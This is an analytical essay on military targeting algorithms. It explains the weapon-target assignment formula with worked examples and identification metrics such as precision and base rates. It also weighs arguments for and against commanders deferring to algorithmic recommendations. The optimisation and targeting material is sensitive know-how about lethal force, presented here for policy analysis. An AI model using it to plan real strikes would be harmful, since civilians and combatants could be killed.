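# Algorithms against humans in military targeting: the weapon-target model and the case for deferring to its recommendations

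## How targeting recommendations are produced and scored

Armed forces use algorithms at several points between collecting intelligence and firing a weapon. Some pick out vehicles in drone footage, some rank people or buildings as candidates for attack, and some work out which missile should go to which target. An algorithm's output is a targeting recommendation when it goes to a person who can accept or reject it. The weapon-target model produces such recommendations by scoring the possible pairings of weapons with targets and selecting the set with the highest score. Operations researchers have studied the underlying problem, called weapon-target assignment, since the 1950s.

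To defer to an algorithm is to accept its recommendation because of its record, without judging the case independently. People disagree about whether a commander should defer to an algorithm that is right more often than the people who would otherwise decide. The dispute is partly moral and legal, but much of it depends on what "right" means, which in turn depends on the algorithm's task and the answer used to score it.

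### From objectives to a strike

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes how NATO forces plan attacks, based on the alliance's doctrine and on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. In the first of six phases, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and the joint force commander turns their guidance into military tasks. Staff then develop individual targets by analysing how the enemy's systems work, vetting the intelligence on each candidate, and validating the candidate against the commander's objectives, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The air, land, maritime and special operations components nominate the targets that pass, and a board helps the commander prioritise them.

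The next step is weaponeering, or choosing the means. Its output is already a recommendation, made by people with the help of software, of the quantity, type and mix of weapons that should achieve the desired effect. In the same phase, specialists estimate collateral damage. The commander uses that estimate to judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the targets to units, the units plan and carry out their missions, and analysts assess the results. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. Much of the selection of targets happens long before any weapon is used. Analysis of a single enemy system can take months, and by an estimate that Ekelhof reports, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work.

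An algorithm can do three different jobs in this process: identification, nomination and weapon matching. Identification means determining what an object or person is, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank or a tractor. Nomination means proposing that the force attack it, and weapon matching means proposing which weapon to use. An algorithm can do one job well and the next badly. A correctly identified tank may be a poor nomination because destroying it would do nothing for the campaign, and a sound nomination may be paired with the wrong missile. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, separates the jobs in a similar way. The Army's cycle is "decide, detect, deliver, assess", and Crifasi puts target recognition under "detect", weapon-target pairing under "deliver", and the ordering of priorities under "decide".

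Public discussion blurs the line between identification and nomination more often than any other. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish systems that process intelligence, such as the company Primer's software for translating and summarising intercepted audio, from systems that nominate targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel. Lavender holds entries on individual people, gives each a risk score based on factors such as phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and then ranks them as possible targets. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Gospel does comparable work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Wood and colleagues regard nomination as the more fraught use because it allows people to hand over the decision about whom to attack,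 but they add that an intelligence system can make the same mistakes, and equally bad ones.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All of these are decision support systems, in which a person decides whether to act on the output. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Such weapons are not new. Ekelhof cites the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which can search for, track and engage incoming threats on their own. Some newer weapons are borderline cases, such as the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile mentioned by Wood and colleagues, whose software can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without its operator.

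The same targeting algorithm can serve as decision support or as part of an autonomous weapon, depending on where its output goes. Suppose an air-defence computer works out which interceptor should meet which missile. If it shows the plan to an officer who can refuse it, it is decision support. If it sends the plan straight to the launchers, the computer and launchers together are an autonomous weapon. The question of deference arises only with decision support, because a person then decides whether to accept the plan. Wood and colleagues also think that the concern with many autonomous weapons is mostly reliability, whereas with decision support it also matters how people treat the recommendations.

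### The weapon-target formula

Of the three jobs, weapon matching has the most exact definition of success. The basic version of the model covers a single exchange of fire with *M* weapons and *N* targets, in which every weapon goes to exactly one target. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write it as

$$\min_{x_{ij}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

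Here *V<sub>j</sub>* is the target value, a number for how much the destruction of target *j* is worth to the side that fires. The kill probability *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the estimated chance that weapon *i* destroys target *j*. The model sets only *x<sub>ij</sub>*, which equals 1 if weapon *i* goes to target *j* and 0 if it does not. A weapon that goes elsewhere contributes a factor of 1, so the product is the chance that every weapon sent at target *j* fails and the target survives. Multiplying this chance by the target's value and adding up over all targets gives the expected value that survives. This sum is the objective function, the formula the model minimises, and it is the model's whole definition of success. Since the total value of the targets is fixed, minimising what survives is equivalent to maximising what the weapons destroy, as Norkin (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target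 Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

Suppose two weapons, A and B, can each be assigned to one of two targets. Target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 6. Weapon A has a kill probability of 0.8 against target 1 and 0.5 against target 2, while weapon B has kill probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. There are four possible plans.

- A on target 1 and B on target 2 destroys an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 11.
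- The swap destroys 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 9.
- With both on target 1, the target survives only if both fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The expected value destroyed is 0.92 × 10 = 9.2.
- Both on target 2 destroys 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

The model therefore recommends A on 1 and B on 2, a plan that depends on considering both weapons together. Olwell and Washburn (2002), in *Internetting of Fires*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, compare the best overall plan with two plans that need no coordination. In the "greedy" plan, each shooter fires at the target with the highest product of value and kill probability for that shooter. Here both A and B would pick target 1, for a total of 9.2. In the other plan, each shooter picks a target at random, which destroys about 8.4 on average.

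How much an optimal plan gains over random fire or local decisions depends heavily on circumstances. It gains little when all targets are equally valuable and all weapons equally good. For twenty shots at ten targets with a kill probability of 0.5, Olwell and Washburn's formulas give 7.5 targets destroyed under the best plan and 6.4 under random fire. Where values and kill probabilities vary, they found cases in which global planning needed half as many weapons as local decisions to achieve the same result. They also note that optimal methods are "bound to win", which bears on every later contest between such a model and a person. An exact optimiser cannot lose a comparison scored by its own objective function, so the comparison shows only the size of its advantage.

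### Who supplies the numbers

People have to produce the target values and kill probabilities that the formula takes as inputs. In a deliberate attack, the values reflect the priorities set by the commander and staff. In air defence, they come from assessing how dangerous each incoming object is, which Pytlak and colleagues treat as a separate task that comes before weapon assignment.

Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, describes software that grades each aircraft or missile by range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type and apparent intent, then uses rules to turn the grades into a threat level. The rules rate a close, fast, low-flying and very lethal object on a strike mission as a high threat, and a distant, slow one on reconnaissance as a low threat. The categories allow 1,215 possible rules. Das wrote a small set based on intuition and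 expert opinion, tuned them in simulation, and let the software interpolate the rest. The user also enters a number between 0 and 1 for how serious the conflict is. The resulting ranking, which an optimiser may treat as data, is therefore expert judgement expressed in numbers.

Kill probabilities are better supported, at least for established weapons. The main official source for them in the United States is the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the group as the sole developer of the Defense Department's joint weaponeering tools. According to DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, the group's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages in the 2025 fiscal year, each with several different weapon-target pairings. But an estimate that is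 accurate on a test range may be wrong against an enemy who jams, hides or moves.

Small errors in these inputs can change which plan is best. In the two-weapon case, if weapon A's true kill probability against target 1 is below 0.6 rather than 0.8, the swap becomes the better plan. The model would still recommend A on target 1, which is optimal for the numbers it was given. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that weapons fail independently, but a single cause, such as a wrong set of coordinates, could defeat both. In the extreme case where B fails whenever A does, using both weapons on target 1 achieves no more than using A alone, and the plan is worth 8, not 9.2.

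The objective function is also a choice, and the best plan can change with it. Norkin lists several alternatives: subtracting the cost of the weapons, requiring a minimum chance of destruction for particular targets, or maximising the chance of hitting every target. None of these versions contains a term for civilian harm, which the NATO process accounts for in the separate collateral damage estimate.

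### A short history, and why large cases are hard

Ash (1959) writes in *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels* that Merrill Flood suggested the model at a conference on linear programming at Princeton in March 1957. In *A Target-Assignment Problem*, Manne (1958) published an approximation that replaced the model's products with a linear problem that the methods of the time could handle. By 1970 the field was large enough for a survey, *A Review of the Literature on the Missile-Allocation Problem*. Kline (2018) notes in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* that most of the work since has taken the defender's side, with interceptors as the weapons and incoming missiles as the targets. Attackers have used models of this family too. Klingman, Glover and Phillips (1989) reported a working application to the deployment and targeting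 of missiles for the US Strategic Air Command. The application's software solved problems with 2,400 yes-or-no variables and 984,000 continuous ones.

The product makes the problem hard to solve. In the two-weapon case, B alone adds 6 to the value destroyed at target 1, but it adds only 1.2 if A is also firing there. A weapon's worth at a target depends on what else is sent there, so one cannot score the pairs separately and take the best. Checking every plan is impractical beyond small cases. Two weapons and two targets allow four plans, ten of each allow ten billion, and 200 of each allow a number of plans with 461 digits. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes their proof a little more cautiously,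 as showing that the problem is "at least weakly" NP-complete, and gives an efficient approximation for cases with a constant number of targets.

For many years the practical solution was to use heuristics, quick procedures that find a good plan but don't guarantee the best one. To meet Kline's test for "real time", a method must produce its answer before the missile arrives. Even software designed to find the best plan can be unreliable. Kline reports that one commercial solver, applied to the standard form of the problem, wrongly labelled its answer optimal about 21 per cent of the time, and that taking logarithms, which turns the products into sums, made it more reliable.

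Exact methods have since improved a great deal. Pytlak and colleagues put the time to solve the original formulation for 200 weapons and 200 targets at several tens of minutes or more. Newer methods consider bundles of weapons for each target instead of deciding each pairing separately. They calculate how much value would survive each bundle, then choose one bundle per target so that no weapon is used twice. Because the number of possible bundles is enormous, the software starts with a few and adds others only when they could improve the plan. This approach can now solve problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets. The dynamic problem, in which new targets appear at random and the defender must decide how much to hold back, remains harder. Pytlak and colleagues handle it by planning several stages ahead, carrying out the current stage, and planning again as new targets appear.

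### Measures of performance

Identification needs different measures, all of which compare the algorithm's or person's answer in each case with a reference answer, called the ground truth. On a test range, the organisers know the ground truth because they parked the vehicles themselves. For photographs, it is usually a label that human analysts attached.

Suppose an algorithm examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It identifies 80 of these and misses 20. It correctly classifies 855 of the other 900 objects as non-targets and wrongly identifies 45 as targets.

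| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Real targets as a share of everything examined | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
| Accuracy | Decisions that match the ground truth, as a share of all decisions | 935 of 1,000 = 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | Share of real targets identified as targets | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of non-targets correctly left alone | 855 of 900 = 95% |
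| Precision | Share of those identified as targets that really are targets | 80 of 125 = 64% |

"Precision" here means the share of objects identified as targets that really are targets, not how close a bomb lands to its aim point. It is the figure that matters most to whoever is about to act on an identification, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. In the example, more than a third of the objects identified as targets are something else. A useless rule that never identified anything as a target would still be 90 per cent accurate.

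Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same algorithm is used in a place with 10,000 objects, 100 of them real targets as before, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it still finds 80 targets but now wrongly identifies 495 other objects. Precision falls from 64 per cent to 14, while accuracy rises slightly, to 94.9 per cent.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Many systems estimate the probability that an object is a target, and someone must set the threshold above which the system treats it as one. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also misidentifies more other objects as targets. An algorithm with a low threshold can therefore have higher sensitivity than a cautious analyst but lower specificity. A claim that an algorithm outperforms people needs both a specified measure and a human baseline, meaning the measured performance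 of people on the same task.

An identification is accurate if it matches the target's label. Weapon matching usually has no such label, so the natural measure of a plan is how close its score comes to the best available. In the two-weapon case, a crew that chose the swap would destroy an expected value of 9 when 11 was possible, or 82 per cent of the optimum. That plan is worse on the given numbers, but it is not the same kind of error as mistaking a tractor for a tank, and it may not be worse if the crew had reason to doubt weapon A.

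Nomination is the hardest to score. Ekelhof's questions for target validation include whether the target serves the commander's intent, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would follow from not attacking it. An evaluator can't settle these questions from a photograph, and will tend to ask instead whether experienced officers would have accepted the proposal, much as Das plans to judge air-defence software partly by the opinion of human operators. This is reasonable enough, but it limits what the test can show. If the officers' approval is the ground truth, an algorithm whose nominations were better than theirs would lose marks wherever the two differed.

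## The case for deferring to the more accurate recommender

The argument for deference applies to tasks with a right answer, such as telling a military vehicle from a civilian one. It has four steps.

1. Targeting errors kill people who should not have died, and they waste weapons.
2. On a defined task, the algorithm makes fewer errors than the people who would otherwise decide.
3. When those people override the algorithm, they are wrong more often than right, so the combined result is less accurate than the algorithm alone.
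4. The commander should therefore follow the recommendation, and refusing it costs lives.

Much of the support for these steps comes from people defending something slightly different, usually autonomous weapons or the use of AI in military planning generally. When applied to targeting recommendations, it supports some steps better than others.

### What errors cost

Few people dispute that targeting errors do serious harm. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, points out that civilians die when commanders do not know they are present or mistake them in good faith for fighters. It adds that using force carelessly is also poor military practice. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed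 it.

The paper lists five ways in which autonomous technology could protect civilians. Weapons could disarm themselves after a time. Software could find civilians in surveillance video, estimate a weapon's effects more accurately, or identify and engage targets automatically. Robots and automatic defences could spare troops from having to shoot back immediately. The paper concludes that states should encourage such technology instead of banning it.

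The bridge is a good example of better guidance, but people had already chosen it as the target. Finding civilians in video and estimating a weapon's effects are closer to what a targeting recommendation does. For these tasks, the paper mostly describes what software could achieve. The only gain it reports from existing practice is in speed, since estimates that once took planners hours or days now take minutes.

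### Human failings as the baseline

The best-known case for machines starts from how badly people behave in war. Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, conducted by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war under such strain, and expects machines to do better eventually, though never perfectly.

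Arkin gives six reasons. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It can carry better sensors than a person, and combine information from more sources in less time. It has no anger or fear. It doesn't have to share people's habit of interpreting new information to fit what they already expect, which Arkin believes contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also monitor the soldiers beside it and report their violations.

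Only some of these advantages of an armed robot apply to a system that recommends targets. Being expendable matters on a street patrol, but a staff officer comparing targets on a screen is rarely in danger. Better sensors and faster handling of information still help. Freedom from anger helps less, because an angry commander can still reject advice to hold fire. The survey covers mistreatment and attitudes, so it does not report how often people misidentify targets, and Arkin gives no error rate for machines. The 2010 article lists telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

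The same record could be a reason to give people better training, stricter discipline and more time to decide. Arkin replies in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that some 150 years of humanitarian law and advances in training have not ended atrocities, and that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". The survey gives this some support. The troops reported that they had received ethics training, yet 28 per cent of the soldiers and 31 per cent of the marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

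The persistence of war crimes doesn't show how many more there would have been without the law and the training. Some of the advantages that Arkin credits to robots, including sensors and combined intelligence, would also help people who had access to them. Arkin (2015) briefly suggests something similar, an advisory system to help soldiers make ethical decisions. If an algorithm is more accurate today, the prospect of better officers in future doesn't justify ignoring it, but the human baseline should be measured again from time to time, using well-trained people who have adequate time and the same information as the algorithm.

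### Formulas against experts

The strongest evidence for following a rule rather than an expert comes from outside war. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared specialists' forecasts with those of fixed formulas using the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the earliest comparison Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether they had held a job, and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

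Two prison psychiatrists also predicted which men would violate their parole. When they predicted that a man would keep to it, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, and the formula was right 86 per cent of the time. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, and the formula was right 51 per cent of the time. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the formula made a prediction for everyone.

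Later reviews found the same pattern across many fields. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average in studies of health and behaviour. According to Recht's summary of their 136 comparisons, the formula was ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 per cent, the two were about level in 48 per cent, and the experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6 per cent. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, list ten fields in which formulas had outperformed experts, including the prediction of success in military training. In one study they describe, bank loan officers were 74 per cent accurate in judging which firms would go bankrupt, and a formula was 82 per cent accurate.

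One reason is that people are better at noticing things than at combining what they have noticed. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which pathologists rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and on overall severity. The overall ratings had very little relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

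Recht's more general explanation is that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge by averages. Suppose that 100 vehicles look identical in the recorded data and that 70 of them are military. The most accurate rule calls all of them military and is right 70 times. An analyst with no further information who labels 70 of them military at random will be right about 58 times. Recht shows that for any group of cases with identical data, the best answer depends only on how often the outcome occurs in the group and on how the evaluator scores errors. A good statistical rule estimates that frequency from past cases and is built around that scoring method.

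Which rule is best depends on how errors are scored. The most accurate rule treats 30 civilian vehicles as military. If the evaluator counts attacking a civilian vehicle as ten times worse than sparing a military one, the best rule leaves all 100 vehicles alone. A formula would do best under either scoring, but the two formulas would give opposite advice.

A formula can also outperform experts and still predict poorly. In a Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues describe, the interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with how parolees fared over the following year. A formula with three factors reached 0.22, which still leaves about 95 per cent of the variation unexplained. A parole board might reasonably prefer that formula to its interviewers, but few people would want to rely on one that weak to decide whom to bomb.

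### Where targeting is similar and where it differs

Identification resembles the tasks Meehl studied. There are few possible answers, a computer can process the images and signals, and analysts review many similar cases, often in a hurry. A consistent rule should therefore have an advantage.

The research on prediction applies much less well to nominating targets. Whether an attack would serve a campaign is an open-ended question, and Meehl regarded expert judgement as indispensable for such questions. In weapon matching, the research applies mainly to the kill probabilities that go into the model.

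Even identification can fail to meet Meehl's conditions, which require the person and the formula to have the same information. The exceptions Dawes and colleagues found came mostly from medicine. In one intensive-care study, a specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system that used only coded data, although an improved version later outperformed such judgements. Soldiers near a target may likewise have information the algorithm lacks, such as that a family has just moved into the building.

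Formulas also depend on the future resembling the past. Recht notes that statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs for this reason. An enemy makes the problem worse by changing on purpose. A militia that learns which vehicles or phone habits attract attention has a strong reason to change them.

Feedback is also poorer for air strikes than for parole decisions. Researchers could follow parolees for a year and count the failures, but an attacker may never find out who was in the car it struck or what became of the cars it left alone. Without that information, nobody can be sure that the algorithm still makes fewer errors than the analysts.

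### When overriding helps

An algorithm can be more accurate than an officer overall and still benefit from the officer's corrections. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and the officer overrides ten of the 100. The joint result rises to 94 if seven of the overrides are right, but falls to 86 if only three are. Overriding improves accuracy whenever more than half of the overrides are right, however poorly the officer would have done on the remaining cases. Comparing their overall accuracy therefore can't settle whether the officer should be allowed to override the algorithm.

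Meehl discussed the same possibility with the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the 90 per cent. Meehl's answer was to record how often experts are right when they say a case is different, and to ignore them if they still do worse than the formula.

In the few experiments that Dawes and colleagues cite, the experts did do worse. In one, people picked the winners of a baseball award after being told about a simple rule that was right 70 per cent of the time. The baseball experts did worse than the novices, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups would have done better by always following the rule. An earlier experiment with psychiatric diagnoses had a similar result. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested this in only a few settings.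 Neither of these two experiments is much like targeting, and people in both had little chance of learning about a broken leg.

### From fewer errors to a duty

If overrides make outcomes worse, refusing a recommendation harms people, and some writers describe refusal as a moral failing. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, is the American official most often quoted on this. He was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress. In January 2021 Work said autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes in battle than people do, and so reduce casualties from misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he added, as Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*.

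Work was calling for research into a hypothesis, not telling commanders to obey the result. A few months later, according to USNI News' *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (2021), he proposed that commanders have an AI specialist on their staff, much as they have a military lawyer, to advise them on matters that could include selecting targets.

Arkin's argument is also conditional. If robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might be a moral imperative to use them, comparable to the one Human Rights Watch saw for using precision-guided bombs in cities. Arkin supports a moratorium until then, and would limit the first such weapons to narrow missions, alongside soldiers and with a human able to override them.

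The bluntest criticism of refusing to use AI concerns decision support. In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) write that ignoring AI's ability to relieve human limitations, and so perhaps increasing the risks to soldiers and civilians, "would be irresponsible and unethical". They argue that military planning overloads people with data and that time pressure makes their biases worse. Aviators given an initial list of good battle positions, for instance, may judge every other position against it. AI could help by sorting through more data, testing rival explanations and speeding up the analysis of enemy systems.

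Meerveld and colleagues want AI to support decisions that remain under human control. They accept that it cannot fully replace human decision-makers, and they warn that a system trained on past decisions can inherit the biases of the people who made them. Their evidence supports giving overloaded staff some help, but they present no data comparing the accuracy of people and algorithms on the same task. Deciding whether staff should accept the algorithm's answer over their own requires error rates for both.

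*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that leaders who abstain are not innocent if they thereby accept harm they could have foreseen and avoided, and that restraint can be "ethically costly". The same chapter warns against confusing a system's technical performance with ethical judgement. A commander who accepted both points would have to justify either following or refusing a more accurate recommendation.

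### How much deference

A policy of deference can be more or less strict, and the stricter versions need more evidence.

| Policy | What the officer may do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Default acceptance | Reject the recommendation for any reason; otherwise it stands | The algorithm is reliable in the cases that nobody examines closely |
| Override with stated reasons | Reject it only after recording a specific reason | Overrides based on specific reasons are right more often than those based on a feeling |
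| No override | Carry it out | Overrides do more harm than good even when the officer has new information |

Research on formulas gives some support to asking officers for reasons. Dawes and colleagues report that a simple weighted sum of the data can reproduce part of an expert's judgement, and that the part it can't reproduce, which presumably includes intuition, has consistently had no relation to accuracy. That is a reason to distrust an officer who merely feels surer this time, but not one who has just seen an ambulance pull up. A written reason helps to tell the two apart and creates the record that Meehl's test requires, but writing it takes time, which an air-defence crew may not have.

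The policy can also treat the two kinds of override differently. An armed force could let officers cancel a recommended attack freely, but require a reason before they attack anything the algorithm classified as civilian. Free cancellation might save civilians while lowering overall accuracy, because officers would also spare some real targets.

Justifying a ban on all overrides would require evidence that they fail even in unusual cases, and Dawes looked for such evidence in university admissions. The psychology department at Oregon had a formula for rejecting weak applicants. Dawes told colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed, then secretly included rejected ones who seemed to have some particular strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. A military staff could run a similar check by mixing rejected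 targets into the cases that analysts review. However, Dawes's check showed only that the committee agreed with the formula. Nobody found out whether the rejected applicants would have made good psychologists.

An officer who has no right to refuse the plan only passes it to the launchers, which a cable could do. The system is then an autonomous weapon in practice, and anyone who wants to ban overrides has to defend it as one.

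## The objection that accuracy scores assume objectives and context

The case for deference depends on counting errors, and critics reply that this requires first deciding what an error is. Their objection contains four claims that need different answers.

- A score assumes what the attack is for. In the weapon-target model, this assumption lies in the target values.
- A score assumes who or what counts as a legitimate target. In tests of identification, this assumption lies in the labels that make up the ground truth.
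- A score assumes how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed target, which determines the right decision threshold.
- A score assumes where and when people will use the system, because every test takes place under particular conditions.

### What the attack is for

The two-weapon case shows how much the best plan depends on the target values. With target 1 worth 10 and target 2 worth 6, the best plan sends weapon A to target 1 and weapon B to target 2. Now suppose target 2 stands beside a block of flats, so that any attack on it will harm civilians, whether or not it destroys the target. The attacker subtracts 4 from the plan's score for that harm.

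| Plan | Original score | Score with the civilian cost |
|---|---|---|
| A on 1, B on 2 | 11 | 7 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Both on 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Both on 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The best plan is now to send both weapons to target 1. The recommendation changes once the penalty for civilian harm exceeds 1.8, the difference between 11 and 9.2, even though every kill probability is unchanged. Under the original score, an evaluator would have marked a crew that chose this plan as wrong, because it achieves only 84 per cent of the optimum. When the score includes civilians, the crew's plan is the best one, and the model's original recommendation achieves only 76 per cent of the optimum.

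The recommendation also depends on how the analyst writes the cost into the formula. If civilians are harmed only when the target is destroyed, weapon B has a 50 per cent chance of harming them, and the switching point doubles to 3.6. At a civilian cost of 3, the first version of the formula recommends "both on 1", while the second keeps the original plan.

Some consequences of a strike appear only later in a war. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to commit more terrorist attacks on civilians (Lindsay 2024, in *The More Dismal Science*). If so, a score that counts only the value of each target overstates what the strikes achieve for a government that wants to protect those civilians.

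### Who counts as a target

Lucy Suchman, a scholar of science and technology at Lancaster University, makes the best-known version of the claim about labels in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020). She argues that military claims of accuracy conflate whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target was legitimate. Better guidance improves only the weapon's chance of hitting the designated target.

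Suchman's title refers to Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers and officials established that nuclear missiles were accurate. Those missiles were aimed at known military installations. In American counterterrorism after 2001, the targets were people without uniforms, and analysts increasingly inferred who they were from phone records, movements and associations. Suchman thinks this was largely ethnic and behavioural profiling, and that talk of precision hid it.

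Suchman's main example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video. For the first training set, people labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories. The Pentagon disclosed little about the categories beyond their number, and Suchman asks what made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". An algorithm that reproduced all the labellers' answers would score 100 per cent even if those answers were wrong.

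Changing the labels can change an algorithm's scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, 80 of the algorithm's 125 identifications were right. Suppose that 30 of the 100 real targets were pickup trucks that the labellers counted as militant because of where they had been parked, and that a stricter reviewer would not count them. If the algorithm had identified 24 of those 30 as targets, the reviewer's labels would lower its precision from 64 to 45 per cent, but its overall accuracy only from 93.5 to 91.7 per cent.

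Suchman cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on 3,341 deaths in drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015 as evidence that a weapon's precision does not establish who is being killed. The dead included 52 high-value targets, 190 children and 534 other people identified as civilians. The remaining 2,565, about 77 per cent, are listed only as "other". These numbers support Suchman's complaint that the public could not tell whom the strikes were killing. However, they can't show how many of the 2,565 were legitimate targets, and the campaign mostly predates Maven.

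Suchman's conclusion that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" these operations goes further than the evidence supports. In another of Suchman's cases, a 2010 attack that killed 23 unarmed people in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, human observers and analysts misread what they saw. An algorithm trained on such people's labels could repeat their mistakes, but one trained on better labels might avoid some of them. The objection is also much weaker for identifying tanks than for deciding whether the driver of a pickup is a fighter, because analysts rarely disagree about what a tank is.

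Later work in this tradition makes broader claims that do not concern how to score an algorithm. Suchman (2023) argues that the ambition to capture the whole battlefield in data keeps US interventions destructive and creates new enemies. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, extends the argument to data collection, arguing that it is biased towards action because it serves to pre-empt future threats. Both claims suggest that a force with a machine for finding targets will look for more of them.

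### How bad each error is

The decision threshold turns an estimate into a recommendation. Suppose that an algorithm puts the probability that an object is a target at *p*. Let *C<sub>FP</sub>* be the cost of a wrongful strike and *C<sub>FN</sub>* the cost of a missed target, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A strike then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C<sub>FP</sub>*, while holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *C<sub>FN</sub>*. Striking is the cheaper choice only if

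$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The rule comes from a machine learning paper, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). If a wrongful strike and a missed target are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful strike is ten times worse, the threshold is 0.91, and if it is a hundred times worse, 0.99. In the example of 100 identical vehicles, 70 of them military, the advice changes from attacking them all to sparing them all once a wrongful strike is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed target.

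Overall accuracy weights every error equally, but the right weights differ between operations. Lindsay (2023) notes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commanders who accept some error in ordinary combat may accept far less in a hostage rescue.

Weights can also reverse a comparison between a person and an algorithm. Suppose a cautious analyst examines the same 1,000 objects, identifies only 30 of the 100 real targets, and wrongly identifies 9 other objects as targets. The analyst makes 79 errors and the algorithm 65, so the algorithm is more accurate. But if a wrongful strike is ten times worse than a missed target, the analyst's weighted error total is 160 and the algorithm's is 470.

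This doesn't yet show that the analyst should decide, because someone could raise the algorithm's threshold. A fairer test would compare the two at every threshold. *Cost Curves* (2006) recommends doing this with plots of the two error rates instead of a single number, which can be worthless when the evaluator knows roughly how much worse one error is than the other. If at some threshold the algorithm finds more real targets than the analyst and makes fewer wrongful identifications, it is the better choice however serious each error is, and the objection about their seriousness fails. Otherwise, the better choice depends on how serious each error is.

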